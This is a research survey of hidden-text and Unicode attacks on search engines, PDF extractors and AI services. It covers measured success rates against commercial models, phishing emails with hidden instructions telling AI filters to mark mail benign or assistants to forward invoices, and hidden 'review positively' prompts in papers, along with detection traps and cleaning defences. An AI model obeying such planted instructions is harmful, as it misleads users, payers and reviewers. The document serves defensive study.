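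Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, tested Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that organisations run on their own servers. In the attack they considered, a fraudster sets up several websites praising an unproven drug, makes the same hidden change to the drug's name on all of them, and advertises the drug on social media under the altered name. People who type the drug's name into a search engine get ordinary results, but people who copy it from the advertisement find only the fraudster's pages, because no other page contains the same string.

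To test Google and Bing, the team published eight versions of each of 100 Simple Wikipedia articles on its own website. One version was unaltered, and each of the others had a different kind of hidden change throughout. The team spent a year trying to get Google to index the whole site, but some pages never appeared. Bing indexed fewer pages than Google, even after the team set up a second copy of the site. Elasticsearch was easier to test because the team could load all 224,219 articles directly.

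The hiding test searched for an article's unaltered title among pages that all had the same kind of change. A page counted as hidden if it was missing from the first page of results. The surfacing test searched all the versions for an altered title and checked whether the page with the same change appeared. The table gives the difference from the unaltered version in percentage points.

| Change | Google: hidden | Google: surfaced | Bing: hidden | Bing: surfaced | Elasticsearch: hidden | Elasticsearch: surfaced |
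|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100 | +6 | 98 | −11 | 99 | −98 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 | +6 | 98 | −5 | 99 | +1 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | −5 | 98 | −25 | 99 | +1 |
| Homoglyphs | 100 | +58 | 98 | −27 | 99 | +1 |
| Direction override | 100 | +59 | 77 | +2 | 99 | +1 |
| Backspace | 100 | −19 | 58 | −58 | 99 | +1 |
| Delete character | 96 | −21 | 69 | −41 | 99 | +1 |

Google evidently ignores joiners and non-joiners, as the Unicode Consortium recommends for searches. Every other change hid nearly all the indexed pages. Bing appeared to have no defence against any of them.

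A surfacing difference of zero means that an altered query found its page as often as an ordinary query found the ordinary page, which is enough for the fraudster. Ordinary pages were easy to find on Bing, so even a small negative difference represents a successful attack. They surfaced less reliably on Google, so the large gains there for homoglyphs and direction overrides are partly due to a weak baseline. Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google treated the ordinary pages and the pages with joiners and non-joiners as duplicates and showed only one.

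Elasticsearch almost never returned pages with zero-width spaces. The team infers that it ignores these characters in queries. It may instead split words at them, as Unicode's word-breaking rules prescribe. A zero-width space after every letter would then reduce each title to single letters, which match thousands of pages.

The team also searched the open web with 100 questions, adding up to nine hidden changes at random positions. Nine direction changes removed 99% of Google's usual results, while homoglyphs removed 77% and joiners 2%. Bing lost 61% to 98%, depending on the type of change. The replacement results came mostly from ordinary websites, most often Wikipedia. Some were documents with accidental text errors. One PDF with broken text on a NASA website came up 80 times for 59 different questions, presumably because its fragments resembled the scrambled queries.

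The attacks also affected two chatbots that searched the web, Bing's GPT-4 assistant and Google's Bard. The team gave each chatbot the article titles and compared the web sources it cited for the altered and unaltered versions. Direction overrides changed all the sources in both chatbots, and homoglyphs changed 93% of Bing's and all of Bard's. The other alterations changed between 18% and 40% of the sources. In a manual test of Grammarly's plagiarism checker with 50 quotations, every altered copy escaped detection. These copies had a hidden change at every letter, probably far more than an attacker would need.

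Boucher and colleagues notified the companies behind the two commercial search engines before publishing, but report no fix. Boucher's thesis, submitted in December 2023, describes the technique as effective against current commercial search engines, although this may rest on the same experiments. By contrast, the thesis reports that a 99-day disclosure process for a related attack, which hides malicious instructions in program code, led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories. There appears to be no published retest of Google or Bing, and Google has since replaced Bard, so the 2023 figures may not describe either search engine today.

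### How PDF programs handled 25 discrepancies

Liu and Ming looked for ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. They gave a language model tables of the objects and settings that the PDF standard allows, and had it propose places where two programs might reasonably behave differently, quoting the exact entry behind each proposal. They treated the proposals only as hypotheses and built test files for them.

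Of the 532 groups of files, 154 produced different images or text when several open-source PDF programs opened them. Liu and Ming kept a method only if the visible page was stable, the extracted text was wrong rather than missing, and one mechanism explained the difference. They made a one-page PDF for each of the 25 remaining methods.

Liu and Ming ran these files through 16 PDF tools. Ten of the tools can both display a page and extract its text. For these, they compared each tool's extracted text with its own image of the page, so a mismatch could not result from a difference between two programs. The other six only supply text to other software, so for these they checked whether the output contained the false text.

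| Displays and extracts | Methods that worked (of 25) | Only extracts | Methods that worked (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pdfium | 22 | PyPDF | 20 |
| MuPDF | 19 | Docling | 18 |
| PDF Expert | 19 | PDFMiner | 17 |
| PDFBox | 18 | Unstructured | 17 |
| Poppler | 17 | OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| Foxit | 16 | LlamaParse | 10 |
| PDF.js | 15 | | |
| Xpdf | 12 | | |
| Ghostscript | 11 | | |
| Adobe Acrobat | 9 | | |

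Adobe Acrobat failed to export any text with several of the damaged fonts, so its low count does not mean that it returned the visible text in the other 16 cases. Liu and Ming classed these failures as a loss of availability, not as false extraction. Such failures could still help an attacker who only wants to keep a word away from a classifier.

Every method worked on at least one tool, largely because Liu and Ming had discarded any candidate that produced no difference in the open-source programs, most of which they tested again. The differences between tools are more informative. A false ToUnicode map worked on 13 of the 16 tools, whereas ActualText worked on only 5, none of which only extract text. The hidden boxes that Eisenhofer and colleagues used successfully would therefore fail on many of the extractors that supply text to language models. Fully transparent text, by contrast, worked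 on all ten tools that also display pages.

### Seven AI services

Liu and Ming tested whether false text reaches a model's answers by using each method in a realistic one-page document. In March 2026, they sent these documents to seven commercial services through each company's official API.

In the summary task, the page was a short news story, and the extracted text contained a claim that was not in the story. The prompt was to summarize the document in two or three sentences. An attack counted as a success if the summary presented the claim as part of the document, but not if the output only warned about hidden text. Liu and Ming read every summary that their keyword search had marked as a success.

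In the question task, the false text altered a short answer. One page displayed the review code "LARK-27", but invisible letters after it made the extracted code "LARK-27XQ9". An attack succeeded only if the model returned the exact false answer. Methods that scramble or reorder a few characters were better suited to this task, since they rarely create a sentence that a model could summarise. Some methods suited both tasks, which gave 36 combinations of method and task.

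As a control, Liu and Ming removed the false text from each document but kept the visible page and the prompt the same. They ran all 36 versions five times on each of the seven services, and none of the 1,260 runs produced the attacker's claim or answer. The successes with altered files are therefore very unlikely to be coincidences.

Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods through its API. The table also gives the results for the companies' chat websites.

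| Service | Official API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen-Long (Alibaba) | 17 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 12 | 0 |

Alibaba offers Qwen-Long only through its API, so the web figure in that row is for a different model, Qwen 3.5.

A method counted as successful if it worked in at least one of ten attempts, which favors the attacker. But most successes were repeatable. Of the 69 combinations of method and service that succeeded in the summary task, 65 worked at least eight times out of ten, as did 96 of the 100 that succeeded in the question task. Ten attempts still leave a wide margin of error, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 72%.

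These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous each weakness is. A trick that swaps a few letters counts as much as one that inserts a paragraph, and some methods are close variants of each other. Gemini 3 had the lowest total through its API, but it was vulnerable to 10 of the 11 methods that hide text, including some of the easiest to use.

### The same model with different software

Liu and Ming found that a service's vulnerability depends more on how it turns the PDF into input for the model than on which model it uses. Three Anthropic models of very different ability (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) were vulnerable to the same 15 methods. If the models themselves had been detecting the false text, the more capable ones would probably have caught more of it.

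A model's vulnerability could also depend on the service used to access it. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 methods through OpenAI's own API but only 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The four that failed on Azure were text beyond the edge of the page, tiny text, text with no height and one of the reading-order tricks, which suggests that Azure filters text by size and position. Sonnet 4.6 was vulnerable to the same number of methods, 15, through Anthropic's API and Amazon's Bedrock cloud.

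Sonnet 4.6 was vulnerable to four more methods on its chat website than through its API, while GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to two fewer. A company that tests a model through the API therefore can't assume that its staff are equally safe when they upload the same file to the chat website.

None of the 25 methods worked against Gemini's chat website on one-page documents, probably because the website used images of the pages. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages before the altered one. The attacks still failed in documents of 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of the 25 methods worked in a document of 120 pages. These included every method that hides or overrides text, 6 of the 8 that rely on missing font data, and 1 of the 3 that change the reading order.

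Liu and Ming suggest that the website switches to text extraction for long documents to save money, since the cost of processing images rises with every page. Users get no sign of the change. The test does not identify the trigger, which could be the number of pages, the file size or the amount of text. The altered page always came last, so the website might have switched methods for the whole document or only for the pages beyond a limit.

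Programs that run language models on the user's own computer are also vulnerable. Liu and Ming tested two of them, Ollama and LM Studio, and could directly inspect the text each one passed to its model. False text reached the model with 16 methods in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Neither program was vulnerable to ActualText, because their extractors ignore it. Three of the files with damaged fonts made LM Studio time out.

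### Remapped fonts on six platforms and in peer review

Two other studies from 2026 tested remapped fonts. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tried them on six platforms whose models can process both text and images. Most of the systems that extracted text from the PDF returned the wrong words, while those that used OCR read the visible page correctly. This agrees with the results for Gemini's website, where the attacks failed as long as the model appeared to be working from page images.

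The same study examined how arXiv, a website for sharing research papers, detects PDFs produced with TeX. Luo and colleagues found that the check relied on the file's metadata and fonts, and that an author could get past it without changing how the paper looks. This attack does not alter the text, but it exploits the same assumption that a file's internal data accurately describes the page.

Li and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 898 papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences. They asked 12 language models to review each paper with and without the hidden instruction to be positive. They measured the effect on papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The table shows the share of these papers whose score rose, for some of the models.

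| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0% | 59.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

Gemini-3-Flash raised the scores of most of these papers to 8 or higher, which would usually mean acceptance, while GPT-5.4 raised almost none that far. In a further experiment on Gemini-3-Flash, the wording of the instruction and its position in the paper made a large difference, but repeating it had no consistent effect.

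The attack may not have caused the smaller percentages at all. Language models can score the same paper differently from one review to the next, and Li and colleagues chose papers that had received low scores the first time. Some of these scores would probably have risen on a second review even without a hidden instruction. The study did not review the unaltered papers twice, so this effect cannot be subtracted from the results.

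The same problem affects another of the study's measures, the share of reviews with fewer negative comments after the attack. This share was between 29% and 42% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores hardly moved, and it was no higher for several models whose scores rose sharply. Much of the reduction in negative comments was therefore probably ordinary variation between reviews.

Some of the samples were also very small. Llama-3.3-70B raised its score for every NeurIPS paper it had initially scored below 8, but there were only about 20 such papers.

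Li and colleagues' percentages combine two steps, the hidden instruction reaching the model and the model then following it. If a paper's score stayed the same, either step could have failed. Liu and Ming largely avoided the second step by planting false statements, which a model has no obvious reason to reject.

### Working out what happened inside

Black-box tests can show that part of a file caused an answer. In Liu and Ming's controls, the attacker's claim disappeared while the visible page and the prompt stayed the same, so the altered part of the file must have caused the claim. These tests can't directly show which component of the service was responsible. When an attack fails, the extractor may have dropped the false text, a filter may have removed it later, or the model may have received both the text and an image of the page and relied on the image.

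Comparing two routes to the same model narrows down the cause of a failure but doesn't establish it, because a chat website may add its own standing instructions or use different settings, and either could affect the answer. The evidence that the PDF software is the main cause is strongest where an extractor would explain the pattern of failures, such as the loss of three kinds of misplaced or shrunken text on Azure.

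Researchers can also compare a service's mistakes with those of known extractors. Liu and Ming tried this with LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models that lets developers choose among several PDF readers. Their two test files were the page that shows the code "LARK-27" with "XQ9" hidden after it, and a file that displays the letters ABC in a font with misleading glyph names.

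| PDF reader | Text returned for LARK-27 | Text returned for ABC |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | The three glyph names |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | The three glyph names |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

With either file alone, several readers give the same output, but using both files distinguishes most of them. Liu and Ming report that the pair distinguishes all seven, although the main outputs they list for PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner are the same. A longer, four-page test file gave a different result for each of the 16 tools in their main comparison.

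In both tests, Liu and Ming already knew which programs they were using. A commercial service may run an extractor that they never tested, or clean up the text afterwards, so a match indicates a type of behaviour rather than a particular program. The company's name is also an unreliable clue, because Adobe's desktop program and its online extraction service each failed on some attack methods that the other handled correctly. In one test on Kimi's website, the displayed log listed PyPDF2 as the PDF reader, but the final answer did not match the log.

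Matching totals are not evidence that Google and OpenAI use the same extractor. Gemini's website with a 120-page document and GPT-5.4 through its API were each vulnerable to 21 methods, with the same number from each of the four families.

### Later versions and the companies' responses

The main measurements of AI services date from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The closest thing to a retest is Liu and Ming's own test of two later models. Opus 4.7 was vulnerable to the same 15 methods as Anthropic's earlier models, and GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to 18, compared with 21 for GPT-5.4.

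The three methods that no longer worked on GPT-5.5 were off-page text, tiny text and text with no height. All three had also failed on Azure, so OpenAI may have added a similar filter for text in impossible sizes or positions. False ToUnicode maps and ActualText still worked. There appear to be no published results for later models, so these figures describe the services in the first half of 2026.

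Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper, and discussions were still under way when they published it. The security company LayerX tested a related attack on web pages, in which a remapped font displayed malicious instructions to the user while an AI assistant read harmless text. Every assistant it tried failed to recognise the threat. All the companies LayerX contacted except Microsoft replied that the problem was outside the scope of their security work, because the attack relied on persuading a person to act.

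## Recorded uses outside the laboratory

People have hidden text or altered characters in phishing emails, invoices, a court filing and research papers. Conferences and teachers have also hidden text to catch people who hand their work to a chatbot. These cases are recorded only when someone notices them, so the record is better evidence of how often people try these methods than of how often they succeed.

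### Split words in phishing emails

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) was searching its customers' email for tag characters, invisible copies of ordinary letters that can carry a hidden message to a language model. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) report in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that the search instead found bulk phishing emails that used the characters to break up words.

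The first version of the search flagged every tag character, including those in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. With the flags excluded, most of the few remaining hits came from security products and researchers' test messages. The daily count then rose from about 21,000 on February 8, a Sunday, to more than 1.3 million on February 9. The campaign later paused every weekend, but the weekdays before February 8 had also been quiet, so the start of the working week doesn't fully explain the jump. The count peaked at 2.37 million on February 26 and dropped sharply after May 15.

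About 96% of the flagged messages came from finance-themed domains and offered business loans and lines of credit. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words. Spammers have long used the zero-width space for the same purpose. Microsoft found no hidden instructions in the messages it sampled.

It is hard to tell whether splitting words with tag characters helped the emails get through. Microsoft says its other protections, such as sender and link checks, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. On the busiest day, that leaves fewer than about 24,000 messages unflagged. Some of these may have escaped because of the split words, but confirming this would require sending the same emails with the words intact.

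ActiveCampaign, the legitimate marketing service that the senders used, compared how its own filters treated messages with and without invisible characters, and told Microsoft that the verdicts were the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the same verdict could mean that both versions got through, and the service had been relaying the campaign for months. Its good reputation with mail providers may have helped the senders more than the invisible characters did.

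The wider campaign started before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they dropped them, so the characters may have brought no benefit. They also made the messages easy to identify, since ordinary email almost never contains them except in three flag emoji.

### Hidden text for AI filters and assistants

Other phishers hide whole passages. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, which the security company StrongestLayer analysed. Its hidden text included an instruction for language models to classify the email as benign. It also included comments in several languages, probably to confuse filters that check a message's language.

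Some hidden text contains no instructions. IT Brew reports that phishers add passages about sportswear, or a love story, in type too small to see, hoping an AI filter will judge the whole message harmless. Wescott, a researcher who had seen a few dozen such emails in one week, told the outlet, "We did not see it work".

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* distinguishes attempts to change a filter's verdict from attempts to make an AI assistant do something, such as forward or delete mail. The email-security company saw few of the second kind until mid-2026. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection the company was finding in real attacks was meant to fool security tools. Hidden text doesn't remove the other signs of fraud, and in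 one of these cases Sublime Security still flagged the email for its suspicious links, urgent language and imitation of a known brand.

By October attackers were also targeting AI assistants. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Sublime observed an invoice fraud with the same two targets on October 22 and published *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents* four days later. Trent (2026) relays the details in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

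The emails looked like ordinary invoice fraud. They went mostly to financial controllers, appeared to come from the head of the recipient's company, and included an invoice for about $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity supplier. A fake chain of earlier replies made the request look familiar, and a 10% discount was about to expire. A tiny block of white text also contained an instruction, written in tag characters, for an AI assistant to forward the email and its PDF to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. If an assistant had followed the instruction, the invoice could have reached the payments staff from a colleague's mailbox.

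Sublime tested the email on several language models. Some responses didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified the email as an attack and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't report that any assistant forwarded the email or that any company paid. The case shows that criminals now write text for AI assistants to read, but it isn't evidence that this earns them money.

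### A court filing in Connecticut

Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that a plaintiff without a lawyer, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut, filed papers in July 2026 with hidden instructions in white three-point type. The instructions told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. They had no chance of working because, as the judge, Walter Spader Jr., wrote, the court doesn't use AI to process documents.

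Someone at the court found the text without software, after noticing that two of the plaintiff's filings had more white space than the others and looking more closely. Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, then downloaded the filings from the court's website and found the instructions too. Later filings contained hidden jokes, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants scene.

The plaintiff called the text an "audit" and argued that it could have only two outcomes. If the court used no AI, nobody would find the instruction, and if it did, the instruction would reveal this. In fact, the court used no AI, but a person found the text anyway.

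Spader imposed a sanction. In his decision, he praised AI tools for helping people who can't afford a lawyer and objected only to the concealment. Anything meant to influence a decision must be on the record, where the other side can answer it. He compared the hidden text to a party arranging for software to talk secretly with a juror. On this reasoning, the attempt is misconduct even if no model reads the text.

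### Instructions to reviewers in research papers

In 2025 readers found hidden instructions in at least 17 papers on arXiv, most of them asking for a positive review. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, an article by the computer scientist Nil Mamano on the Blog of the APA, explains the discovery. Authors submit a PDF to a conference, but arXiv encourages them to upload the LaTeX source as well, and anyone can download it. The source showed the commands that made the text white and almost microscopic. Some authors later removed the instructions, but arXiv keeps every earlier version.

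Many of the instructions had identical wording, so authors probably copied them from each other. One author told Mamano that the idea came from a post on X. The author believed that a chatbot had written an earlier review that led to a rejection, and that the organisers had done nothing about it. The author compared the hidden text to hot sauce put in a lunch to catch a colleague who steals food, since it harms nobody who follows the rules.

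The analogy fails in one respect, because hot sauce punishes the thief, while a request for praise rewards the author and disadvantages authors who hid nothing. The machine-learning conference ICML instead compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. It does accept hidden text meant only to detect AI use. Mamano asked why the author hadn't used a neutral trap, such as a request for a risotto recipe. The author hadn't thought of it at the time, but pointed out that a reviewer who noticed something so odd could easily work around it.

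Conferences have since begun to check for hidden text. One cited "scientific misconduct" in rejecting a paper by the author Mamano interviewed, although its rules had not explicitly banned the practice. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) quotes ICML's 2026 rules, which strictly forbid authors from using prompt injection and require rejection of any paper that contains it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says the conference keeps a list of people who break its ethics rules and may share their names with other conferences and journals that ask.

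Nobody has shown that any of the 17 papers got a better review. Controlled tests suggest some could have, because several models raised their scores sharply when a paper contained such an instruction. Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hidden text. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without changing the science, AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45. The rewriting is visible on the page and breaks no current conference rule.

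### Uses that leave no record

The count of 17 papers relies on source files published by arXiv, so it misses papers whose authors cleaned the source before uploading it or submitted only a PDF. Microsoft's count covers one family of characters in the mail of one company's customers, so it would have missed the same emails if they had used zero-width spaces or Cyrillic letters instead. In Connecticut, the clue was a gap on the page, which a remapped font or alternative text over visible words would not have left. All these counts are minimums, and there is no good way to estimate the true totals.

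Successful uses are probably the least likely to become known. A reviewer who pastes a chatbot's praise into a form has no reason to inspect the PDF, and if the conference bans chatbots, the reviewer also has a reason to keep quiet. The author who hid the text won't report it either. Measuring a success rate therefore requires experiments that run the same document through the system with and without the hidden text.

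### Conferences that set traps for reviewers

ICML has itself used hidden text to detect reviewers who copied from chatbots. For its 2026 conference, it set up two policies, one allowing reviewers to use language models to understand papers and polish their writing, and the other banning models completely. It then hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers. If a chatbot followed them, its answer would contain a recognisable mark, which would identify reviewers who uploaded a paper and pasted the answer into the review form.

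According to Baumann and colleagues, the check flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking the ban, which the reviewers concerned had explicitly accepted. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), a statement by the conference organisers, reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because they belonged to 398 "reciprocal" reviewers caught breaking the ban. Reciprocal reviewers review in return for submitting their own work. Another copy of the statement gives 506 reviewers, probably the total caught, including some with no paper that could be rejected.

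The flagged reviews are the best recorded evidence that hidden text works, because in each case it apparently reached a model and changed its output. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers used a chatbot without being flagged.

Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) argue for such traps in *IntraGuard*. They say that chatbots can't yet judge whether research is new, but that some reviewers still delegate entire reviews to them. They cite an analysis by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, which classed 15,899 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference, or 21%, as entirely machine-written. These reviewers didn't necessarily break the rules, because Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that allowed models for writing reviews. But the figure suggests that a ban would need some means of enforcement.

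Ma and colleagues built a tool that adds hidden text to a paper in about one second, and tested it in 17,844 cases with seven chatbot set-ups and papers from 12 venues. Hidden text that asked the chatbot to include a secret marker in its review worked in up to 84% of cases, and text that tried to make it refuse or display a warning worked in up to 76%. The absence of the marker therefore does not prove that a person wrote the review. Baumann and colleagues go further and call ICML's policy impossible to enforce.

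### Teachers and copied answers

Teachers have a similar problem with homework. Mamano reports that some already hide prompts in assignments. There appears to be no count of how many teachers do this or how many students they have caught.

*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* describes a free web tool that adds an instruction in tag characters to the text of an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the reply should begin with a reminder to work honestly and end with a fixed code. The argument for the tool is partly about fairness, since programs that guess from style whether a machine wrote an essay are unreliable and wrongly accuse non-native speakers of English more often than others. Some AI companies could mark their models' output, but teachers have no control over that, while they can change the assignment themselves.

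The tool was tested 12 times on each of 13 model set-ups, and six of the set-ups never produced the code. It has not been tested on students' work. The code is visible on the last line of the reply, so a student who reads to the end can delete it. The tool therefore catches only students who hand in an answer without reading it, which is the behaviour it is meant to detect.

AI assistants may answer a hidden question even when they don't follow a hidden command. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth only in the PDF's extractable text. Neither assistant followed a hidden request to identify itself, but both solved the sixth problem. They also told the user that this problem wasn't on the printed page, which would warn any student who read the answer. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once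 per assistant.

### Screen readers and false accusations

Howard points out that assistive technologies use the same extractable text as other software, including text hidden in a PDF. A blind student may hear an instruction hidden to catch cheating read aloud as part of the assignment, with nothing to indicate that sighted classmates can't see it. If the instruction is to mention a certain word, a student who follows it in good faith will appear to have cheated. The same can happen to someone who copies the assignment into a plain-text editor, where white or tiny letters look like the rest of the text. Ma and colleagues aimed to keep the page, the file size, and functions such as highlighting unchanged for honest reviewers, but they don't mention screen readers in their stated goals.

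Markers can also turn up by chance. ICLR 2026 had 75,800 reviews. If one honest review in a thousand contained the marker phrase, a conference of that size would wrongly flag about 76 reviews. Requiring two unrelated, equally rare phrases would reduce the expected number to less than one.

A marker can't establish that a chatbot wrote an entire review, although Ma and colleagues say that they eliminate the risk of false accusations by targeting only such reviews. The marker may also appear if a reviewer reads the paper carefully, asks a chatbot for a summary, and copies one sentence of it. This matters less under a total ban like ICML's, where any use breaks the rules, than at a conference that allows some help.

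Penalising a reviewer by rejecting their own paper also punishes the co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review. A reviewer who discovers the organisers' hidden text might also wrongly blame the paper's authors, since ICML rejects papers when authors hide such text themselves.

Teachers could avoid some of these problems by announcing the trap in advance, as *On Seeding Watermarks* recommends. The tool's built-in reminder is a poor substitute because it is also hidden and doesn't explain how the check works. A clear notice would let a student with a screen reader ask which instructions to ignore. However, a dishonest student who read the notice could avoid the trap by retyping the question without the hidden text.

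## Tests of character cleaning

Cleaning software can undo many character tricks before the text reaches the feature extractor. Most of the classifier experiments described earlier did not include this step. Two studies from October 2026, Shill and Nandi's *Attacking Only Half the Data* and Mady, Li and colleagues' *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested it on detectors of AI-written text. In both, cleaning removed most or all of the effect of homoglyphs and zero-width characters. Cleaning can also damage legitimate text, especially in languages other than English.

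The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Remove or flag invisible and direction characters.
2. Apply NFKC, a form of normalisation that replaces stylistic variants of a character with the ordinary one.
3. Replace lookalikes using a confusables table.
4. Flag words that mix scripts.

Suppose a file contains the word "attack" with three changes. The first letter is Cyrillic а, the second t is a full-width t (U+FF54), and a zero-width space follows that t. A careful reader might notice the full-width t, which is a wide version of the Latin letter for use beside Chinese and Japanese characters.

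| Step | Text after the step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [U+0430]t[U+FF54][U+200B]ack | |
| Remove invisible characters | [U+0430]t[U+FF54]ack | Removes the zero-width space |
| NFKC | [U+0430]ttack | Makes the full-width t ordinary |
| Confusables table | attack | Replaces Cyrillic а with Latin a |
| Mixed-script check on the text before the table | [U+0430]ttack | Flags Cyrillic and Latin in one word |

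No single step repairs all three changes. The script check has to run on a copy of the text saved before the confusables table is applied, because afterwards the word is entirely Latin.

### Invisible and direction characters

Deleting all invisible characters rarely harms English prose, but it can damage emoji and text in other languages. According to the Unicode Consortium, the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka looks wrong without its zero-width joiner, and the Malayalam word for eyewitness needs a zero-width non-joiner. The emoji of a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate emoji. Deleting tag characters turns the flag of Scotland into a plain black flag.

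A cleaner can delete joiners and non-joiners except where they serve a purpose. The consortium's rules for identifiers, such as usernames, permit a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. They also permit joiners and non-joiners in certain letter combinations in Indian scripts. A joiner inside "attack" meets neither condition, so a cleaner following these rules would delete it but keep the non-joiner in a Persian word. The rules are imperfect because most of the sequences they permit in Tamil look the same with or without the joiner. A cleaner also needs a separate rule for emoji.

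Deleting a direction control doesn't restore what the reader saw. In Boucher's payment example, removing the override would leave account 4321 in the text, although the page showed 1234. The cleaner has to work out the displayed order and rearrange the characters to match. Similarly, deleting only the backspace from the earlier example leaves "atztack". Neither October study tested direction or deletion controls, so their good results apply only to homoglyphs, zero-width characters and extra spaces.

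### What NFKC changes

The Unicode Consortium defines four normalisation forms. NFC combines a letter and its accent into one character where possible, as in ü, and NFD splits them. NFKC and NFKD do the same, respectively, but also replace "compatibility" variants, which Moe and Roald note can differ in both appearance and meaning. NFKC therefore turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, splits the joined ﬁ into f and i, and removes the styling from mathematical letters.

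Cyrillic а is not a variant of Latin a, so NFKC leaves it unchanged, and a cleaner also needs a confusables table.

NFKC can change the meaning of mathematical formulas. It turns 10² into 102 and a bold x into an ordinary x, although many papers use one for a vector and the other for a number. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC loses information and is most suitable for restricted uses such as identifiers, and it recommends NFC for general text. Cleaning only a working copy preserves the original document, but the classifier's features still come from the altered formula.

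### Confusables tables and skeletons

The consortium's confusables table is part of Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*. It was designed for comparing identifiers, such as domain names, usernames and the names of variables in a program. In *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, rurban gives the example of a short program that appears to set every number in a table to zero but clears only the diagonal, because one of its variables is a Cyrillic і.

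To compare two identifiers, software converts each into a "skeleton":

1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen.
2. Split accented letters into a letter and an accent, using NFD.
3. Remove invisible characters that software can normally ignore.
4. Replace each remaining character with the one the table gives for its shape.
5. Apply NFD again.

Two identifiers are confusable if their skeletons match. Both "attack" and "[U+0430]ttack" have the skeleton "attack", so a website could refuse one as a username if somebody already had the other.

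The table replaces m with rn, so "modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern". This is useful for finding a deceptive pair of names, but a skeleton isn't corrected text, and a word counter that received skeletons would miss both words. The Unicode Consortium says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". The m entry causes false alarms even in comparisons. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo describes a tool that drops it for this reason.

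The table also groups characters more broadly than a reader would. If one character looks like a second and the second looks like a third, the standard treats all three as confusable. This keeps the comparison simple and fast, but it also matches some characters that a reader would not confuse.

Cleaners that use the full table for replacement must also run NFKC before the table. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* identifies 31 characters that the two convert differently. One is the long s in old printing, which the table turns into f and NFKC turns into s. "Congreſs" becomes "Congrefs" if the table comes first and "Congress" if NFKC does. The other 30 are styled versions of capital I, zero and one. Running NFKC first resolves all 31 conflicts and makes many other entries unnecessary. paultendo kept 605 of the 1,402 entries that convert a single character into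 a Latin letter or digit.

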